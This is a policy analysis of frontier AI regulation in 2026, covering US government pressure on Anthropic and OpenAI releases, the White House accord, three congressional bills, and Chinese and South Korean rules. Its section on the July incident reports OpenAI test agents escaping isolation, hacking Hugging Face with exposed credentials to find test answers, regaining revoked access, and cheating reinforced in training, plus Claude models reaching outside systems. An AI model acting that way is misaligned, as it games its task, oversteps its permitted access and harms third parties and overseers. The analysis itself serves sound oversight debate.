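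Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the government had applied. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt to get round its safeguards, so recalling a model over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a "statutory process" with clear rules. Altman had told the Senate a year earlier that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

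### Whether a release needs clearance

OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses these two cases to argue that the programme is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the same government carried an implied threat. The administration reportedly finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them.

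The promise in the June order is only that the order's own section on frontier models creates no licence. The Commerce Department used export controls, which rest on other law, so the administration could stop a release and still keep to the order's wording.

A US company with a model that is very good at hacking would therefore take a large commercial risk by releasing it against the government's wishes. In that sense the critics are right, but it is less clear that every frontier model needs approval. The evidence is two cases within a month, both involving models with strong cyber abilities. In Anthropic's case, the government acted after the release, following months of cooperation on testing. A developer whose new model is better at chemistry or law but no better at hacking may face no such pressure.

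The arrangement also lacks the features that make a licence tolerable to companies. A drug maker knows what evidence the regulator wants and can challenge a refusal, but Anthropic had no published criteria or deadline. The Center for American Progress, a frequent opponent of the administration, worries that officials could use this discretion to reward friends and punish critics. In its example, one political party gets early access to a powerful model before an election while the other gets none. It also points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

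The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it would let Congress give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The Center and Anthropic therefore both object more to the secrecy and lack of rules than to the power itself. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that governments might abuse their control over AI development. They had a formal licensing regime in mind, and abuse is easier to hide in an informal one.

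### The July intrusion

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face reported an attack by an AI agent on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agent was its own. The models obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release.

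How OpenAI found out is disputed. According to California's complaint, the company admitted that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes an internal security alert on 19 July, which staff linked the next day to the attack on Hugging Face. Even in that account, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

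Other companies had similar cases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. In October it emerged that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

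### Loss of control or poor security

Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that many people had dismissed the warnings as alarmist. People disagree about whether the July incidents proved the researchers right.

Sceptics argue that OpenAI built a system to hack and then failed to contain it. Newport, a computer scientist, sees no "rogue" agent and blames "OpenAI's sloppiness". Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that people had relaxed the normal controls, underestimated the model, and designed a test that rewarded reaching the objective. The Associated Press reported in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that some experts think OpenAI was wrong to blame its technology at all.

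OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company had deliberately switched off safeguards it applies to released models. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents getting forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how serious it was. The models also got into some accounts on other services using login details their owners had left exposed. A researcher quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said of these accounts that "the front door was left open". If this is the whole explanation, the remedy is better isolation, better monitoring and timely warnings to managers.

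The other side can argue that a better-isolated test would have contained the models' behaviour without removing it. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, and one agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", yet the agents went ahead. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately found ways to cooperate. When staff closed off their access in early July, the agents regained it within days by other means. Some kept going long after they had found the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the test required more. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the main model's training, and that the training had reinforced it.

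Buckley fairly points out that the AI did not "want" to hack anything, but this doesn't count against the warnings. The governments at Bletchley had warned of "unintended issues of control", which a model can cause by focusing too narrowly on its assigned task. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in cyber operations.

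OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it to both misaligned models and weak safeguards. A company that may be sued has some reason to stress how new and surprising an accident was, so its admissions about the safeguards are more persuasive than its account of the misaligned models.

The incident was not loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, because Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI shut the models down. But their three conditions of capability, tendency and setting were all present to some degree. The incident is good evidence that a developer can go days without noticing what its own models are doing. It provides little evidence about extinction risk, because the models were pursuing only a test score.

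Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, offers a way to reconcile the two views. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done it for years. But models are now capable enough for a mistake in testing to reach the outside world. The same sloppiness with a model from 2023 would probably have harmed nobody. So even if poor security was the cause, developers will need much better security as models improve, against their own models as well as against thieves.

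Both explanations support duties to contain models under test, report incidents and admit outside inspectors, but they differ on whether to slow development. Someone who blames only OpenAI's precautions would let training continue once the company had fixed them.

### From "hoax" to accord

Pressure for a stronger response grew quickly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House unveiled a "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*), which the next section discusses. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The pause letter of 2023 had demanded an immediate stop, whereas these employees wanted governments to have the means to slow development.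 By August OpenAI was also writing about "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks.

Trump's public statements on AI risk went back and forth. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according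 to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

Trump opposed binding rules throughout, but he began to speak of risks that someone had to manage. His words are also a poor guide to what his government will do, since its most forceful act, the June directive, came three months before the "hoax" remark.

### What the companies agreed to

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

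1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and how well it follows human intentions, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
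4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The passage on hacking clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The other layers fill a gap, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit. The accord also calls for outside audits, which California does not require and Illinois will not require until 2028.

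But the accord is much clearer about who should check the controls than about how good those controls must be. Mascellino mentions no limit on acceptable risk, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish what they find. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedures even if those procedures are weak. Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House commitments of 2023 but are not among the accord's six signatories. The earlier commitments also covered privacy, children and discrimination, while the risks named in the new accord all concern security or control.

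Trump gave the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The request makes loss of control an official subject of study, a month after Trump mocked the most extreme version of that worry.

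The task force is also building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. After the visa applications case, its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

The accord had set no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists from a White House statement:

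| What each company will do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

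Hiring an auditor by December 31 is easy to verify, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company writes its own standards, which are due in January. The accord also remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

A company could make these promises enforceable in California by writing them into its SB 53 safety framework. The federal government has stronger means of pressure, as Anthropic found in June, but it has not said whether it would use them over a missing audit.

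## The frontier AI bills before the US Congress

Three bills in Congress would turn much of what the companies promised in the White House accord into law. Under the FRONTIER Act, government-licensed private inspectors would check the largest developers. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release a model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer. None has become law.

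### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After collecting comments for seven weeks, they introduced a reworked version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face two days earlier.

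The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three groups:

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
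| Very large | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also let a licensed verifier assess their safeguards at least every six months |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions to move up a group. A developer that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would therefore have only the lightest duties, the same flaw as in SB 53.

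The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

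The bill would treat safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The firm in the economic argument runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $5 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $5 billion a year. If its model brings benefits of $20 billion a year, it would pass with no precautions. Yet a $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. The useful comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and the harm it prevents, but the bill compares the total benefit with the total risk.

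The bill's list of reportable incidents is better than California's because a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This requirement might have covered the July attack, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, and the attack would not have qualified under the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the release, internal use or development of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which, read literally, would include a present risk of a disaster that is still far off. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary's order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and it would have to describe the danger and the conditions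 for lifting the order, an explanation Anthropic did not get in June.

Developers could face fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the $50 billion firm skipped a $1 billion precaution that its framework promised, one continuing violation would cost it at most $365 million a year, so the fine alone would not change its decision. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the firm to comply.

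The bill has two weaknesses that its sponsors could easily fix. First, the new under secretary in charge of AI security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous distilled model might stay outside the law. Second, frameworks and audits would start a year after enactment, but the verifiers' assessments would start a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take a client, so the assessments would never start if nobody qualified.

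### Preemption

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The July bill would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, leaving catastrophic risk to Congress, but states could have kept regulating several present harms through laws on subjects such as child safety.

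There is a reasonable case for national rules. Pandemics and cyberattacks can cross state lines, and Congress can draw on the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories, which no state can. But these reasons support only a federal minimum. Supporters of a federal maximum also have to show that stricter state laws would do harm.

So far the patchwork of state laws is small. The three laws are similar, and a company can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest requirements, such as by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Their heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford the legal help they need to comply. The argument against a patchwork would be stronger if California adopted the governor's November recommendations, because a state order to shut down a model would affect users everywhere.

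Preemption also has a timing problem, because all three state laws will be in force by January 2027, while most of the FRONTIER Act would take effect at least a year after enactment. One supporter quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready". In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption was so sweeping that passing it would have done more harm than good. The sponsors narrowed the preemption before July, but ARI still found the result unsatisfactory in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

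On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Like the other two bills, the revised act would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They consider the revised act the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

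Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision, though Trahan has said they are still talking. He had presented uniform national rules as a main purpose of the July bill, so Trahan may have lost her Republican partner by dropping them. Not every Republican will necessarily object, since Celeste Maloy of Utah supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

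### The SAFE AI Act

Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". The sponsors justify the bill by citing public safety, infrastructure and national security, and do not mention extinction.

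The bill would apply to developers of frontier models. Government evaluators working inside each company would test a model before the company released it or used it internally. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

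Testing before internal use might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. But a government evaluator on site might have followed up on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face is an obvious example of a victim. Like other liability rules, this one would work better for damage on the scale that Hugging Face suffered than for a catastrophe.

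Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable, since CAISI would have to write standards and hire people to apply them. The EU phased in its rules for models over two years.

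### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

Schiff emphasizes long-term risk more than the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act do. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he recalls years of hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" and describes the summer's rogue agents as "science fiction come to life". Two years earlier, Scott Wiener had defended SB 1047 by insisting that the dangers it addressed were not science fiction.

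Licensing and a power to block differ mainly when the regulator does nothing. A developer that has had no answer can't release its model under the MONITOR Act, but can under the FRONTIER Act. An overworked regulator would therefore delay harmless models under the first bill and miss dangerous ones under the second. Which mistake is worse depends on the model. Waiting a few months for a better coding assistant is a real but limited loss, while nobody could undo the release of weights that help a novice start a pandemic. That favours licensing for the few models whose tests show dangerous abilities, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but it is a weak reason to license every frontier model.

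Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies might prefer the statute because they would at least know what they had to prove. Approval before release would still miss dangers from models that developers don't plan to release, such as the OpenAI prototype that was mainly responsible for the July attack.

### Government or private testers

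One argument for government testers is that a developer pays its private verifier, which will want to keep the client. Bullock has warned that evaluators who face no standards will compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Government evaluators don't need the developer's business, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm may not have.

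The main difficulty with government evaluation is staffing. The EU's unit for evaluating models has 36 people, and governments rarely match the salaries that AI companies pay. Evaluators who answer to the Commerce Department would also answer to the president, and the events of June showed how much harm a government can do to one company without publishing its reasons. Private organisations can hire faster, and a biased one would not have power over every developer.

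The July FRONTIER Act tries to keep private verifiers honest by licensing them, setting rules on conflicts of interest and letting the government order repeat assessments. It also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

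Dividing the work between government testers and private auditors would make sense. Government testers are best suited to testing for dangerous capabilities, where secrecy and independence matter most, and CAISI already has testing agreements with five leading developers. Private auditors can check whether a company has a working risk committee or has secured its model weights, which is closer to what auditors do in other industries.

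### Recursive self-improvement

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Its supporters fear that progress could become too fast for anyone to oversee.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model doubles the speed of research on the next. The next four take six months, three months, six weeks and about three weeks, so the company builds five models in less than two years. A verifier that reported every six months could find that three new models had appeared since its last report, unless it noticed in time to file an extra one.

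The example assumes that AI can speed up all of the work. If half of the original 12 months is spent on experiments and training runs that can't be shortened, no model will take less than six months to develop. The dispute is therefore mostly about bottlenecks, and nobody knows how much they will slow progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthropic sells AI and campaigns on its dangers, so it could have reasons to exaggerate, but it can also see how much of its own research AI is doing.

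The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, brought the subject to Congress. More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the letter. The bill would have CAISI track how much of the research behind later models is done by AI systems.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI act on its findings. The agency could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

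Limits on inputs, such as training compute, would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, which have no agreed unit. But a company with better algorithms could get more from the same compute, and an American limit would not bind Chinese developers, which is why the employees asked for an international effort. These are good reasons not to fix a number in the statute now, but weaker reasons to deny CAISI the power, since Congress would struggle to pass a law in the time it takes two of the faster models in the example to appear.

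The 18-month delay is most serious here. If Clark is right, companies could automate AI research before CAISI had the authority to limit it.

### What the companies propose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. In his example, a 90-day wait would hardly matter at first, but the fifth model would take almost four months instead of three weeks. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government authority to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

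OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In August it urged California to strengthen SB 53, and by early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

Anthropic's own draft bill was much weaker than Amodei's plan. The company had been circulating it to members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Outside evaluators would have assessed developers, but the evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Hashim adds that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to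 the department or the evaluators.

The judge would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, objected that the draft didn't tell judges to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would have overridden the three states' frontier laws and stopped state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a dangerous model might become harder than it already was.

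After the June directive, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because a court can protect a company from an official with a grudge. But judges can review an order after it takes effect, as they do with many emergency measures. The draft would have made the public bear the risk while the court decided. Hashim acknowledges that it had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

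Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". One version of this charge is that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. The bills give this version little support, because the July FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials slow down the leading laboratories. Evaluators inside every frontier laboratory could still discourage a well-funded newcomer, and established companies would find it easier to influence a regulator they dealt with every day.

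The leaked draft better fits another version of the charge, that companies ask for regulation and then write it so that it barely restrains them. The draft would have replaced state laws with federal rules that only Congress could strengthen. This doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere. A company can fear both its technology and its government, and his November plan includes a power to block training that the October draft made very hard to use. The company may have changed its mind, or its lobbyists and chief executive may want different things.

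Altman's record is harder to interpret because he has changed his position on regulation twice since 2023. Members of Congress can ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic support the provisions that would cost the companies most, such as the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act, without having to decide what Altman believes.

### Narrower proposals and the next Congress

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu had once said he would need to know what harm such a law would stop, and the July attack was an example. A shutdown switch is inexpensive and sensible, but someone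 has to know when to use it, and OpenAI's agents had been operating for days before the company noticed.

In September senators from both parties negotiated over a duty of care for AI developers, similar to the one at the centre of SB 1047. Such a duty adapts well to new technology, because what is reasonable changes with what developers know, but companies may not learn exactly what it requires until a court decides. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill.

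Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

In early December the July FRONTIER Act was still pending, and Trahan's revision had lost its Republican co-leader. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft that its sponsors had not introduced, and the MONITOR Act was only days old. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

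Democrats will control the new Congress, which should help these bills, since most of the sponsors are Democrats and the majority party chooses which bills get hearings and votes. Democratic control also makes broad preemption less likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who still opposes binding rules, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

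Republican support therefore still matters, and Maloy, Moran and Obernolte are the most likely to offer it. Winning that support may require bringing back some limit on state laws. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would not apply until January 2029, the month his term ends.

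## China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China, South Korea and the United Kingdom each address present harms and catastrophic risk differently from the European and American laws. China reviews chatbots and similar services before public release, mainly for harmful or forbidden content, and addresses the risk of losing control of AI through official advice. South Korea covers both kinds of risk in one law but does not yet fine most companies that break it. The British government promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on developers of the most powerful models, but now argues that one country can't do this alone.

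### China's review before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services offered to the public in the summer of 2023, when American developers had made only voluntary pledges. A provider whose model could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly with customers, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

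This registration requirement is closer to a licence than anything in the EU's AI Act or the American state laws. But it depends on a service's influence on the public, not on how dangerous the underlying model is. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only internally would not need to register it.

A national standard of April 2025 sets out how to carry out the assessment. It is voluntary, but a company that ignored it would presumably find the compulsory review harder to pass. The standard covers 31 risks concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A model could do well on all of these and still help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

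China's written rules give discrimination more weight than the EU's Code of Practice does, because providers must deal with it before release. But the pre-release review also enforces political censorship, so it protects the government as well as users. The Measures' stated purposes are the healthy development of generative AI, national security and the public interest.

### Loss of control in Chinese guidance

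A different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, brought the risks of weapons and loss of control into Chinese policy. A national standards committee and the state's computer emergency response centre published it in September 2024 and updated it a year later as Framework 2.0. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications, and those to society. These include the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and the loss of human control. Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, which many Chinese companies release.

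An official from the emergency response centre said the aim was a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, went further in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, writing that the framework protects national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity", as China Daily (2025) reported. The last phrase refers to existential risk without using the term, although a researcher's commentary carries less authority than the framework itself.

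China has also added AI to its emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, President Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The plan's list is weak evidence for this, since it also includes network data security incidents, most of which cause no deaths. The framework's references to weapons and loss of control are better evidence.

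Guidelines from September 2025 give AI companies more detailed advice on emergencies. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of users' prompts and models' outputs. The response has four stages: preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery. Most of the incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, are closer to ordinary cybersecurity problems than to extinction risks.

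The binding rules and the advice therefore cover rather different risks:

| Chinese text | Status | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Registration and assessment of public services |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | Binding | General provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risk |
| Basic security standard, 2025 | Recommended | How to test for the 31 risks |
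| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Advice | All types of risk, including weapons and loss of control |
| Emergency guidelines, 2025 | Advice | Preparing for incidents and responding to them |

Chinese developers have mostly promised to test their models without saying what results would make them stop. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The update added a reference to the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as possibly meaning catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

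The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a document much closer to a Western safety framework in July 2025. Models that cross its "yellow lines" need more safeguards and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can halt development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain. The two organisations offered the framework as an example for other developers, and no Chinese rule requires anyone to follow it. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every frontier developer to maintain such a framework and test for catastrophic risks. The state could add those tests to the reviews it already conducts before models are released.

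China has some of the expertise needed for the kind of capability evaluations that Western safety frameworks rely on. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute tested 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often untrained people could use a model to produce complete attack code.

Qiao and colleagues wrote a 2026 review for the China-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. They include "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" among five broad areas, but consider crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing because these already cause harm. They say the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe are still poorly understood. The review does not represent any government's position, but it shows that Chinese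 researchers and companies can discuss extinction openly.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, the law has three parts: transparency rules for generative AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for AI in sensitive uses.

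The safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the level California uses. Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. All three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 were American, so this part of the law may not yet apply to any Korean company.

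Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending, regardless of training compute. They require measures such as risk management, user protection and human oversight. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both these rules and the compute-based ones. Both would apply to a very large model that a bank used to decide who gets a loan, but only Articles 33 to 35 would apply to a small credit-scoring program. The Korean law therefore doesn't rely on a compute threshold to address discrimination.

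Enforcement is much weaker than this structure suggests. The science ministry normally orders a company to correct a problem before fining it, and no fine can exceed 30 million won, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. That is roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. A foreign developer would have no reason to fear the fine, though it might take a corrective order seriously to protect its reputation or its access to the Korean market. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that companies can also be fined for refusing inspections or failing to appoint a representative in Korea.

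The ministry has also suspended most fines until at least January 2027. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that companies had asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused. The duties have therefore been legally binding since January 2026, but the ministry generally isn't investigating breaches. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or violations of human rights, according to the US International Trade Administration.

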